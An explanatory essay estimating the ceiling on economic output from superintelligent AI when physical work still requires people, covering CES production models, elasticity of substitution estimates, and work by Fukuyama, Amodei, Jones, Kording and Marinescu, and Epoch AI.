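# Limits on Superintelligence's Economic Advantage While Physical Work Needs People

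## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at all or nearly all cognitive work, which is work a person can do entirely through a networked computer. Many economic models assume a weaker form, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Neither kind of AI needs a body to do this work. Physical work, which includes skilled work such as surgery as well as wiring, mining and assembly, requires a person or machine on site. Researchers disagree about how much an economy could gain from nearly unlimited cognitive work while people still have to do most of the physical work, and about how many years that situation would last. The answer matters to governments because the country with the best AI may have fewer factories and electricians than its rivals.

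### AI and physical work in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checkers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, an article in Understanding AI, placed the proof at the end of a six-month run that included OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September and its release of 706 significant results at once in October. These results show how fast a field can move when all of its work,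 including checking, runs on computers. They do not by themselves amount to superintelligence, because it is unsettled whether the same skill extends far past mathematics and code.

The pace of construction still depends on human crews, even when the building is for AI. OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe's vast Stargate data centre complex outside Abilene, Texas, created 9,000 construction jobs, according to Oracle, as Texas Public Radio reported in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). Electrical subcontractors receive 45 to 70 per cent of a data centre's construction budget, according to their union, and Stargate has hired many of its electricians away from local housebuilders. One builder said in April 2026 that his houses were taking two months longer to finish, according to KSAT's *Data center boom strains Texas homebuilders' need for electricians* (2026). An electrical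 contractor who could afford to pay $20 an hour lost five workers to the data centre, which paid $35. New electricians need years of apprenticeship to get a licence.

Power lines need the same kind of worker. KBIA's *Study: AI growth requires huge electric grid upgrades* (2026) reports a federal estimate that about 4,000 miles of American line will need replacing each year for the next few decades. POWER's *Bridging the Gap* reports that 89 per cent of firms that build transmission, distribution and storage have at least some difficulty finding qualified people. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the sector must raise its active apprenticeships from 45,000 in 2024 to 65,000 a year to meet new demand alone, not counting the replacement of retirees.

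In medicine, a drug discovered with AI still has to be tested on people. Insilico Medicine (2026) used generative AI to discover rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. In September 2026 it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase III trial, the large late-stage test that regulators require. The trial is to enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks, because the doctors want to measure how much lung capacity patients lose over a year. The lead investigator expects three to four years between the start of Phase III and final approval, if things go well. AI firms also sell simulated trials that take a month or less, and one start-up had correctly predicted five of six recent trial results when KSL published *AI companies run virtual drug trials* in October 2026. So far drugmakers use these simulations to decide which human trials are worth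 running, not to replace them. That could save a good deal, since regulators approve only about 12 per cent of drug candidates.

These cases don't show how tight the limit would be under superintelligence. In Abilene, the data centre got its electricians by paying more, which left housebuilders short of them. Any serious estimate of the limit has to allow for the fact that scarce workers can move to wherever their work is most valuable.

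### Fukuyama's binding constraint

In his October 2025 essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the case for a limit in its broadest form. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines will become more intelligent than people in certain respects. But he argues that the binding constraint on growth (the scarce thing that sets the pace, so that adding more of anything else does little) lies in how intelligence interacts with the material world, not in a shortage of intelligence. Humanity, he points out, already has more collective brainpower than at any time in its history.

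Fukuyama argues that the planet cannot give 8 billion people an American standard of living, and that at 10 per cent annual growth China, America and Europe would soon run short of farmland, water and energy. He also thinks no amount of superintelligence could simulate physical objects well enough to replace trying a design, watching it fail and changing it. A smart machine might plan a better mousetrap, but someone or something else has to make it. He adds that people have drawn the wrong lesson from the internet age, since software spreads at almost no cost while makers of physical goods reach diminishing returns much sooner.

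The political part of the argument responds to an engineer at a leading AI firm who suggested that AGI could soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like. He says the obstacles are residents who do not want to pay for it, unions that fear for jobs, shopkeepers who do not want their streets dug up, a finance minister with other priorities, and, in some cities, armed gangs that make their living reselling water.

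The argument about materials is the weakest of these, because economic growth measures value, and a better medicine may use no more material than a worse one. Fukuyama also gives no figures for how soon anything would run out. He states his claim about experiment too absolutely. AI can speed up invention by reducing the number of failed rounds of physical testing, although the remaining rounds still take time and physical work. The water example is convincing, but it would hold just as well in a world full of robots, so it is little evidence of a need for human labour in particular. Fukuyama himself expects huge productivity gains from AI and mentions robotaxis, but he doubts that growth will be explosive.

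The explosive forecasts he has in mind are for growth of 10, 15 or 20 per cent a year, whereas rich countries now regard 2 to 3 per cent as substantial. Over twenty years, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year becomes about one and a half times as large. At 10 per cent it becomes nearly seven times as large, and at 20 per cent about 38 times.

One way to get such numbers is to treat AI as extra workers. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* uses a standard formula in which output is proportional to the workforce raised to the power 0.6 if machines and productivity stay the same. Doubling the workforce then raises output by about 50 per cent. For output to grow 20 per cent a year, total labour, human and artificial, would have to double roughly every two and a quarter years. That is not a demanding pace for software that copies itself onto new chips. But the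 formula counts an AI worker as equal to any other worker, including an electrician, and Fukuyama's objection, in economic terms, is to that assumption.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published a year before Fukuyama's essay, framed the question more exactly. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and has a commercial interest in optimism about AI, though he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate existing laboratory equipment and tell people what to do. Its ability to instruct people makes possible AI-directed human labour, which is physical work done by people whom AI plans for, trains and instructs, so AI could improve physical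 work before there are capable robots.

Economists use "marginal return" for the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay fixed. Amodei's example is an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He proposes looking at intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what period.

His answer depends on what else the task needs. Cells grow and chemicals react at their own speed, and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and the laws of physics set fixed limits.

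Amodei still expects the returns to be high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. His best evidence is that some of these discoveries came late. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that a shortage of ideas held up progress, at least in that case.

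Amodei's list of factors doesn't include the number of electricians or factories. The factors he names mostly govern how fast AI could discover things, whereas the problem in Abilene is producing more of something people already know how to build. He also argues that hard limits may constrain intelligence at first, but that it could later be used to get around them, for instance by developing cell-culture methods that replace slow animal experiments. On this view the constraint is real but temporary, and the remaining question is how long it will last.

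### Ideas from economics and robotics

In a bakery, flour and ovens are complements, meaning each is more useful when there is more of the other. Extra flour is worth little to a baker without an oven. Butter and margarine are substitutes, since a baker who runs out of one can usually use the other. A bottleneck is an input that is scarce and hard to replace. If the bakery has ten bakers and one small oven, the oven is the bottleneck, and an eleventh baker adds almost nothing to the day's bread.

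Some economists call a bottleneck a weak link. Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford, writing in the Taipei Times in 2026, describes discovery as a chain that can fail at one weak link. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold, although the engines and software worked. He argues that as AI automates the early stages of invention, people move to the remaining stages and become the decisive bottleneck there. Much of what they know has never been written down. Foreign delegations travelled to Henry Ford's factories because no blueprint contained the routines of the shop floor. Frey's examples are good evidence that such knowledge is hard to copy, but they don't show how quickly a very capable AI could learn it by working alongside people.

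The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose bakers' wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of running dough mixers. If the bakery responds by raising its ratio of mixer hours to baker hours by about 5 per cent, σ is 0.5. If it raises the ratio by about 20 per cent, σ is 2. When σ is below 1, mixers replace bakers so poorly that the bakery spends a larger share of its money on bakers even though it uses relatively fewer of them, whereas when σ is above 1, mixers replace bakers easily enough that the share falls.

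Output approaches a ceiling as cognitive work grows without limit and physical work stays fixed if σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is below 1, but not if it is 1 or higher. This elasticity also tends to rise as people have more time to adjust. A bakery can do little about its wage bill this week, but it can rebuild its kitchen around machines over five years. Amodei makes the same distinction between the short run and the long run.

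An older form of the argument is Baumol's cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A string quartet still needs four players for half an hour, as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times more per hour. Musicians' pay has to rise anyway, or they would leave for better-paid jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. As a result, the activities that improve fastest tend to shrink as a share of spending, while the share spent on slower ones grows. Windows on Theory gives this as one explanation for why American output per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year even though computing power, following Moore's law, has grown at about 40 per cent a year. The other explanation it gives is that good ideas are getting harder to find. If that is the main reason, superintelligence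 would relieve the shortage directly, so we can't tell from the historical record whether Fukuyama or his opponents are right.

All of this assumes that physical work will stay hard to automate. The usual reason for thinking so is Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation in the 1980s that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse. A computer can beat almost anyone at chess, but clearing a cluttered kitchen table, which a child can do, has been far harder for a robot. The common explanation is that sight, balance and grip evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do not notice how difficult they are. The paradox describes the order in which machines have acquired skills but doesn't predict how long the gap will last. According to Windows on Theory, there is no fundamental reason why the tasks robots can handle should grow in complexity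 much more slowly than those of other AI, though the cost of making robots may fall more slowly than the cost of running software.

### Four claims that need separate answers

Fukuyama's conclusion is about the rate of growth, but his point about farmland and water concerns how large an economy can become, and his point about trial and error concerns how long a product takes to develop. People on both sides of the debate conflate such claims, though evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

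A **limit on the level of output** means that output can approach some multiple of its present size but not exceed it, however much cognitive work AI supplies. Windows on Theory gives a rough example in which cognitive labour makes up 30 per cent of the economy. Automating all of it then raises output by at most about 42 per cent, not counting any new ideas that AI brings to other industries.

**A limit on the growth rate.** An economy might grow indefinitely, but no faster than its slowest-growing essential input. If factories, mines and trained workers can expand by only 5 per cent a year, and AI does not increase what each of them produces, output will settle at about 5 per cent growth. A low ceiling on the level of output, by contrast, still allows very fast growth for a while. A total gain of 42 per cent adds about 3.5 per cent a year if it takes a decade, but more than 12 per cent a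 year if it takes three years. A forecaster who predicted explosive growth would therefore be right until output neared the ceiling.

A **delay** postpones a gain without making it smaller. Suppose AI discovered a hundred drugs as promising as rentosertib in one month. Each would still need years of trials, but the trials could run side by side, and the successful drugs would arrive together. If hospitals could run only ten trials at a time, the delay would become a limit on the rate at which new drugs arrive.

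**A limit on one country's lead over another.** This claim is about the ratio of one country's output to another's. If two countries start with equal output and AI can add at most 42 per cent, a country with AI can get at most 42 per cent ahead of one without it by this route alone. A delay that affects both equally does not reduce the leader's head start. A rival with more factories and skilled workers might gain more from the same AI once it had it. How soon that happens depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology to firms and countries that did not invent it.

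An estimate can start with the level of output, which depends mainly on how much of the economy is physical work and how easily cognitive work can replace it. The next step is to account for how product development, the supply of workers and materials, and the arrival of robots affect output over time. We can then work out growth paths and compare countries.

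## Calculating the ceiling on output when thinking is nearly free

To estimate the ceiling on output, economists usually start from a CES production function, a standard formula for output from two or more inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution. For cognitive work C and physical work P it reads:

Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. If we measure everything relative to today, so that C, P and Y all start at 1, a 1 per cent increase in cognitive work initially raises output by about α per cent. In a competitive economy each input is paid its marginal product, so α is also the initial share of income that goes to cognitive work.

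### Deriving the ceiling

The algebra is easiest when σ is 0.5, because ρ is then −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/[α/C + (1 − α)/P]. As C grows, α/C shrinks towards zero, and output approaches P/(1 − α). The same thing happens for any σ below 1. The exponent ρ is negative, so C^ρ vanishes as C grows and only the physical term remains. With P still at 1, output rises at most by the factor

(1 − α)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

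Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that people could do 34 per cent of American job tasks remotely. This is only a working value for α, because it is a share of tasks rather than income. With α = 0.34 and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1/0.66, or 1.52 times today's output. Output approaches the ceiling quickly. Ten times as much cognitive work gives 1.44 times today's output, and a thousand times as much gives 1.51. By then the price of cognitive work has fallen so far that its share of income has dropped from 34 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, even though there is a thousand times more of it.

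The ceiling depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.9 it is about 42 times today's output, but a thousandfold rise in cognitive work yields only about 6 times today's output, and getting even halfway to the ceiling would take about 19 million times today's cognitive work. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = C^α × P^(1 − α), which has no ceiling, yet the same thousandfold rise yields only about 10 times today's output. Showing that σ is below 1 therefore establishes that output has a limit, but not whether the economy would come close enough for the limit to matter.

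### Moving displaced workers into physical work

The calculation so far leaves out what happens to the people who used to do cognitive work. In practice, many of them would look for physical jobs, a movement economists call labour reallocation. This reallocation raises P, and the ceiling rises in proportion.

Suppose that cognitive workers make up the same share of the workforce as of income, and that all of them move. Physical work then grows from 1 − α of the workforce to the whole of it, an increase by the factor 1/(1 − α). Multiplying the old ceiling by this factor gives

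(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With α = 0.34 and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is about 2.3 times current output. If only half of the displaced workers move, physical work grows by 26 per cent and the ceiling is about 1.9 times current output. This is close to Epoch AI's pessimistic case, in which American GDP could roughly double under the same assumptions. In its optimistic case, where σ is 10, output rises more than tenfold.

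| σ | Ceiling if nobody moves | Ceiling if half move | Ceiling if all move | Output after a thousandfold rise in cognitive work, nobody moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.91 | 2.30 | 1.51 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 53 | 64 | 6.1 |
| 1 | none | none | none | 10.5 |

*All figures are multiples of today's output, with α = 0.34.*

When σ is low, moving people from cognitive to physical work raises output more than the AI's own cognitive work does. At σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work alone raises output by 19 per cent. Moving all the cognitive workers into physical jobs as well brings the total gain to 81 per cent. Even if σ were zero, so that extra thinking was worthless without extra physical work, output could still rise by 52 per cent, because a third of the workforce could move to physical work.

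The "all move" column is probably too generous. Cognitive workers tend to earn more than average, so their share of the workforce is smaller than their share of pay, and fewer people would move into physical work than the formula assumes. Changing jobs is also slow. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models displaced cognitive workers who must search for jobs in other occupations, and a software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician. In the paper's most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages end up 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations end up 34 per cent higher. That gap gives people a strong reason to retrain, so the "nobody moves" column describes the first few years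 better than the long run.

### Jones's 2 per cent and 19 per cent

The best-known low estimates come from Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-developed that model. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) imagines that America suddenly had infinite software. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, and he concludes that the country would be just 2 per cent richer, because production needs many different tasks and the ones that software does not perform would limit total output.

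*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the formula behind this, which is the same ceiling as above if no workers move to other work. For an input with a small share s of GDP, an infinite supply raises output by roughly s × σ/(1 − σ). The gain equals the input's share only when σ is 0.5. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinite software would add only about 0.9 per cent to output, and at 0.75 about 6 per cent.

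The arithmetic is sound, but the 2 per cent covers only tasks that software already performs. It leaves out any work that a program might take over from an accountant or a chemist. The example is good evidence that one very cheap input need not transform an economy, but we can learn little from it about superintelligence, which would take over many such new tasks.

Jones's second figure is closer to that case. The essay's journal version appeared in summer 2026. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor, reports the essay's calculation that GDP would rise by 19 per cent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, taken as 50 per cent of economic inputs. The blog does not give the elasticity, but we can infer it. With α = 0.5 the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which equals 1.19 when σ is 0.2. An elasticity of 0.3 would raise GDP by 35 per cent, and 0.5 would double it.

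A second set of assumptions gives the same number. Jones and Tonetti's draft of March 2026 assumes that labour receives two thirds of GDP and that half of this labour is cognitive, which makes α one third. With σ = 0.3, the formula gives 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or 1.19, a gain of 19 per cent, although the draft reports 18 per cent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) gives 0.2 as the elasticity in Jones's work, so the more likely explanation is that Jones lowered the elasticity and raised the cognitive share between the two versions. An earlier summary, described in *The Compounding Fail*, put the gain at roughly 50 per cent over a decade, which is what the formula gives for a share of one third and an elasticity of 0.5.

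The headline estimate has been both 50 per cent and 19 per cent because two assumed numbers differ between versions. None of these versions includes displaced workers moving into other work. The March draft gives cognitive labour, other labour and capital a third of GDP each, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. On those figures, if every displaced cognitive worker moves, other labour doubles and the gain rises from 19 to 48 per cent without any new capital. If firms also double the stock of buildings and machines, output reaches nearly 2.4 times its starting level. Building that much would take years, but 19 per cent is the limit only if workers never move and firms never add capital.

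The ceiling also applies only to a fixed list of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider a distant future in which machines do 95 per cent of tasks without limit and people keep the last 5 per cent, such as rewiring a renovated building or sitting up with a patient who has dementia. The ceiling is 3.6 times the starting level at σ = 0.3, and 20 times at σ = 0.5. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is right if machines can do every remaining task and people can build more of those machines. Until then, the elasticity still determines how much the unautomated tasks hold back output, and Jones expects the large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks.

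### Shares of labour and shares of GDP

One route to 19 per cent assumes that cognitive labour is half of all inputs, and the other assumes that it is half of all labour. The second share is smaller, because labour in the United States receives only about 65 per cent of business income and the owners of capital receive the rest. Treating half of labour as half of GDP, while keeping σ at 0.3, would give a gain of 35 per cent instead of the correct 19.

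The same problem affects the working figure of 0.34, which Epoch AI derived from job tasks. If those tasks account for 34 per cent of wages, they account for about 22 per cent of GDP (0.34 × 0.65). The ceiling at σ = 0.5 then falls from 1.52 to 1.28, which reduces the maximum gain from 52 per cent to 28 per cent.

Epoch AI's formula contains only workers, so it uses the share of labour. That is the right number if the stock of buildings and machines grows in step with the work that people and AI do, because total output then grows in step too. This assumption is reasonable over several decades but not over three or four years, because factories and power stations take years to build. A short-run estimate should use the share of GDP instead.

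### Kording and Marinescu's model of intelligence saturation

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), by neuroscientist Konrad Kording and economist Ioana Marinescu, presents a fuller model. It treats machines and workers separately and lets workers choose between a physical sector and an intelligence sector. Its central idea comes from the study of movement, where an effector is anything physical that acts on the world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, but once they are working at their physical limits, more intelligence adds nothing. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

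The model has three equations. Physical output P comes from physical capital K and physical workers L_P:

P = [0.7K^ρ + 0.3L_P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Intelligence output I comes from AI capital A and the remaining workers L_I, where m is the share of intelligence tasks that AI performs:

I = [m^(1 − r)A^r + (1 − m)^(1 − r)L_I^r]^(θ/r)

A third equation combines the two:

Y = [0.2P^ρ + 0.8I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Because θ is slightly below 1, doubling the intelligence sector's inputs slightly less than doubles its output. This slows the approach to saturation but does not change the ceiling.

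| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between the two sectors | 0.6 (ρ = −0.67) | Borrowed from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing |
| Elasticity between capital and labour in the physical sector | 0.6 | The same manufacturing estimates |
| Elasticity between intelligence tasks | 2.2 (r = 0.55) | Estimates for similar physical goods |
| θ | 0.94 | Estimate for professional services |
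| Physical capital | 1.38 | 4.6 units per physical worker, with 30 per cent of workers in physical jobs |
| AI capital | 9 | Chosen so that AI is abundant |
| Weights of 0.7 on physical capital and 0.2 on the physical sector | – | Chosen to produce wages that rise and then fall |

The last row matters most for judging the results. The model's best-known prediction, that automation first raises wages and then lowers them, holds at the baseline because two of the weights were chosen to illustrate it. The paper states this and invites readers to try other values.

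Workers move freely, so there is a single wage. At the baseline values, it rises whenever output grows proportionally faster than the number of physical workers. Solving the equations at those values shows that output has nearly quadrupled by the time AI performs 30 per cent of intelligence tasks, while the physical workforce has grown about 3.3 times, so the wage is about a third higher than at the start. From there to full automation, output rises by another 47 per cent, but the physical workforce grows by 67 per cent. As more people share the same machines, the wage falls by about 19 per cent from its peak and ends only about 7 per cent above where it began. The early jump is so large because the model assumes that a big stock of AI is already available for firms to use.

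The results depend on the chosen weight and elasticity. If the physical sector has a weight of 0.35, wages rise throughout. If the two sectors substitute for each other more easily, with an elasticity of about 0.9, automation raises output more, but wages end well below their starting point because customers can switch from the physical services people now provide to virtual ones.

Those results hold the amount of AI fixed. Kording and Marinescu also run cases in which AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while AI capital keeps growing. If AI capital doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold in that time, and wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every 24 months, it grows less than sixfold. Wages then rise more slowly but still do not fall, because the extra AI makes physical workers more productive fast enough to offset the crowding. To make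 wages fall at this slower pace, Kording and Marinescu have to raise the elasticity between the sectors to 1.33. Wages then drop before full automation and recover slowly afterwards. They can keep growing for as long as AI does, because there is no saturation above an elasticity of 1.

Kording and Marinescu conclude that saturation contradicts the idea of a singularity, or unbounded growth. That is true within their model, but the ceiling is not especially low. At the baseline values, output could still rise 3.2 times between AI taking over the last intelligence task and saturation. Doubling physical capital would then raise the ceiling by about another 50 per cent. Kording and Marinescu treat everything except AI as nearly stationary because American capital grows by only about 3 per cent a year, but in their own model the arrival of so many extra physical workers raises the return on physical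 investment. They also point out that nobody has directly measured the elasticity between the two sectors. The model is good evidence that output can have a limit even when AI is abundant, but it is much weaker evidence about where that limit is.

### Reading a one-off rise as permanent growth

A ceiling describes the level of output, though people often mistake it for a growth rate. Epoch AI notes that if its pessimistic doubling of GDP took ten years, the economy would grow by more than 7 per cent a year on average. Once output gets close to the ceiling, this source of growth stops. Extending the 7 per cent rate for thirty years would give an eightfold rise, but the calculation supports only a doubling.

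The same mistake can also make a gain look too small. A 19 per cent gain spread over twenty years adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, which would be easy to overlook in a single year's statistics, even though the country would end up permanently 19 per cent richer.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb. Growth in output per hour sped up while people were adopting it and slowed again once the market was saturated, but the level of output per hour stayed higher. They contrast the light bulb with technologies whose effects on growth last longer, and they regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question.

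Research is the most likely way for AI to raise the ceiling on output, because new ideas could increase what each physical worker and machine produces. But in Korinek and colleagues' model, a single increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas without raising its long-run growth rate, and physical tasks hold back research just as they hold back production. Even in the extreme scenario, the boost to research adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways in which research and automation could speed each other up.

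## Choosing the two numbers that set the ceiling

The ceiling on output depends on α, the share of work that AI can take over without a body, and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work. Surveys of what people do at work give a fair idea of α. Nobody has measured σ well, so economists borrow values from other pairs of inputs, and these range from almost 0 to about 13.

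### Counting jobs, tasks and wages

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) sorted nearly 1,000 occupations by whether people could in principle do them entirely from home. It used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, and ruled out an occupation if its workers reported any one of 15 obstacles, such as working outdoors every day or spending most of their time walking. The remaining occupations made up 37 per cent of American jobs and 46 per cent of wages. If everyone works the same hours, these jobs pay about 45 per cent more on average than the others.

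Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Epoch AI study, had the language model GPT-4o label each task in the same database as remote or not. It labelled 34 per cent of the tasks as remote. But only 13 per cent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and only 18 per cent had all of their top three.

One study counts jobs and the other counts tasks. A job count has to class each job as either entirely doable from home or not. Dingel and Neiman's survey rules classed 98 per cent of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, a result they thought sensible given how many schools were teaching online at the time. Classing those teachers as unable to work from home would cut the total by about six percentage points. Barnett suspects that the job count is so much higher than 13 per cent because the pandemic lowered people's standards for what they could do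 adequately from home, though the survey answers used for the job count date from before the pandemic. A task count can split a teacher's job into parts, but it doesn't measure how much each part is worth.

In the ceiling formula α is a share of income, so it should be measured in wages. Employers pay for whole jobs, so we don't know what they pay for each task. As a rough correction, we can assume that remote tasks earn the same 45 per cent premium as remote jobs, which raises Barnett's 34 per cent of tasks to about 43 per cent of wages. A reasonable range for the United States is therefore 34 to 46 per cent of wages, or 22 to 30 per cent of GDP. Poorer countries need lower figures. On Dingel and Neiman's classification, fewer than a quarter of jobs in Mexico and Turkey could be done from home, compared with more than 40 per cent in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

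Firms may not hand over every task that AI can do. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) starts from a midpoint assumption that AI could eventually automate 60 per cent of tasks, then reduces that by a fifth, to 48 per cent, for the costs of checking AI's work, accepting legal liability and fitting it into existing systems. The first figure is below 100 per cent because some tasks need physical manipulation, social and emotional judgement or new creative work, and because some laws require a human. Superintelligence would by definition remove most of the limits on judgement and creative work. The deduction for adoption costs is more relevant in the early years, and applying it to the range above would give 27 to 37 per cent of wages.

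### Jobs that are partly physical

A surgeon reads scans, plans operations, performs them and writes notes. Dingel and Neiman's method counts only 5 per cent of jobs in the group that includes doctors and nurses as possible from home, so it puts almost all such work on the physical side. To estimate the ceiling, it is better to split the surgeon's hours between physical and non-physical work and then ask what happens to the hours that AI frees.

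*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do some of the tasks more cheaply than people, firms give those tasks to machines, and workers spend all their time on the rest. Suppose a teacher spends 40 per cent of her hours on planning and marking and 60 per cent on physical work in the classroom. If AI takes over the planning and marking, she can spend all her hours in the classroom without changing jobs, which increases her physical work by two thirds.

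Movement from remote to physical tasks within existing jobs could be large. Suppose the 13 per cent of occupations whose top five tasks are all remote have a typical number of tasks, all of them remote. They would then account for 13 of Barnett's 34 percentage points, and the other 21, or about 60 per cent of all remote tasks, would be in mixed jobs. Barnett assumes that half of displaced remote workers switch to physical tasks. That looks plausible if so much of the switching can happen within existing jobs, where workers don't have to retrain for a new occupation. But a surgeon with more time to operate still needs a free operating theatre, so the gain may have to wait for new buildings.

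*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) divides work differently. In its model, machines perform physical actions, and a cognitive input from people or AI directs them. The two are complements whichever source the cognitive input comes from. Under this division, even cutting is partly cognitive work, because the surgeon decides from moment to moment where to move the blade, and α would be far higher than 46 per cent. The division suits an economy with capable robots. But until a machine can do the cutting, the hospital has to hire the surgeon's judgement and hands together, so her hours in theatre belong with physical work.

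### Barnett's three sources for the elasticity

Barnett first looked at 2020, when about a third of American workers moved their work home within weeks. He reasoned that if remote and in-person work were strong complements, output should have collapsed. Instead, American GDP fell by about 9 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because millions of people left the labour force. He then fitted a CES function to American data since 2008 and got an elasticity of 12.9, which he says to take "with a huge grain of salt".

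There is good reason to distrust the estimate drawn from the 2020 shift to remote work, because two problems push it upwards. First, a critic who replied to Barnett points out that the tasks that moved online that year were the easiest to move. Accountants could work from home and bricklayers could not, so the accountants' success tells us little about whether remote work could have replaced bricklaying. Second, government spending held up output in 2020, which makes the economy look more adaptable than it was.

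A more basic difficulty is that the accountant did cognitive work both before and after the pandemic. The experiment shows how easily a task can change location, but we need to know whether much more accounting can make up for building fewer walls. In CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home*, Dingel and Neiman warned against using their job shares to estimate output, because jobs that can be done at home and jobs that can't are probably complements in important ways.

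More formal work on the pandemic has the same limitation. Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2021), in *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and Its Consequences*, estimated an elasticity of about 5 between working at home and working at the office. They also found that home working became about 46 per cent more productive during the pandemic, which is another reason output held up. In the published version, Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2024) describe home working as a complement to office work. Both versions compare two places where the same office worker might sit.

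Another possible explanation for 2020, which Barnett considers, is that far more tasks can be done remotely than his count suggests. He argues that this makes little difference, because a larger remote share would also mean large gains from automation. But those gains would still be much smaller than in his optimistic case. With remote work at 60 per cent of all work and σ at 0.5, the ceiling would be 2.5 times today's output if no displaced workers moved to non-remote work, and about 4.4 times if half did.

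His second source is research on skilled and unskilled labour, on the grounds that jobs requiring a degree are more likely to be remote. He uses a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, which puts the elasticity at about 4. The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), gives a lower bound of 2. But an earlier draft by the same team, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021), reached the opposite conclusion. It collected 729 estimates from 76 studies, with a mean of 1.9, and after corrections arrived at 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States.

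The reversal comes from the way researchers measure this elasticity. Most of them estimate how much the wage gap narrows when skilled workers become more plentiful, which gives them 1/σ, and then invert it to get the elasticity, σ. An estimate of 0.7 for 1/σ means an elasticity of 1.4, while 0.25 means an elasticity of 4. As 1/σ approaches zero, the elasticity grows without limit, and individual studies have reported anything from −437 to 1,000. Errors in the data tend to push estimates of 1/σ towards zero, which makes σ look too high. In 2021 the team concluded that journals were also too reluctant to publish low elasticities, so both corrections lowered σ. In 2024 they corrected for bias in 1/σ instead, and found that journals had favoured high values of it. This bias mattered more than the errors in the data, so the corrected elasticity went up.

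Even a reliable figure would be hard to apply to AI. Skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other partly because a graduate can stack shelves, which a language model can't do. The proxy also misclassifies a lot of work, since surgeons are highly skilled but do mostly physical work, and many call-centre workers have no degree but work entirely through a computer.

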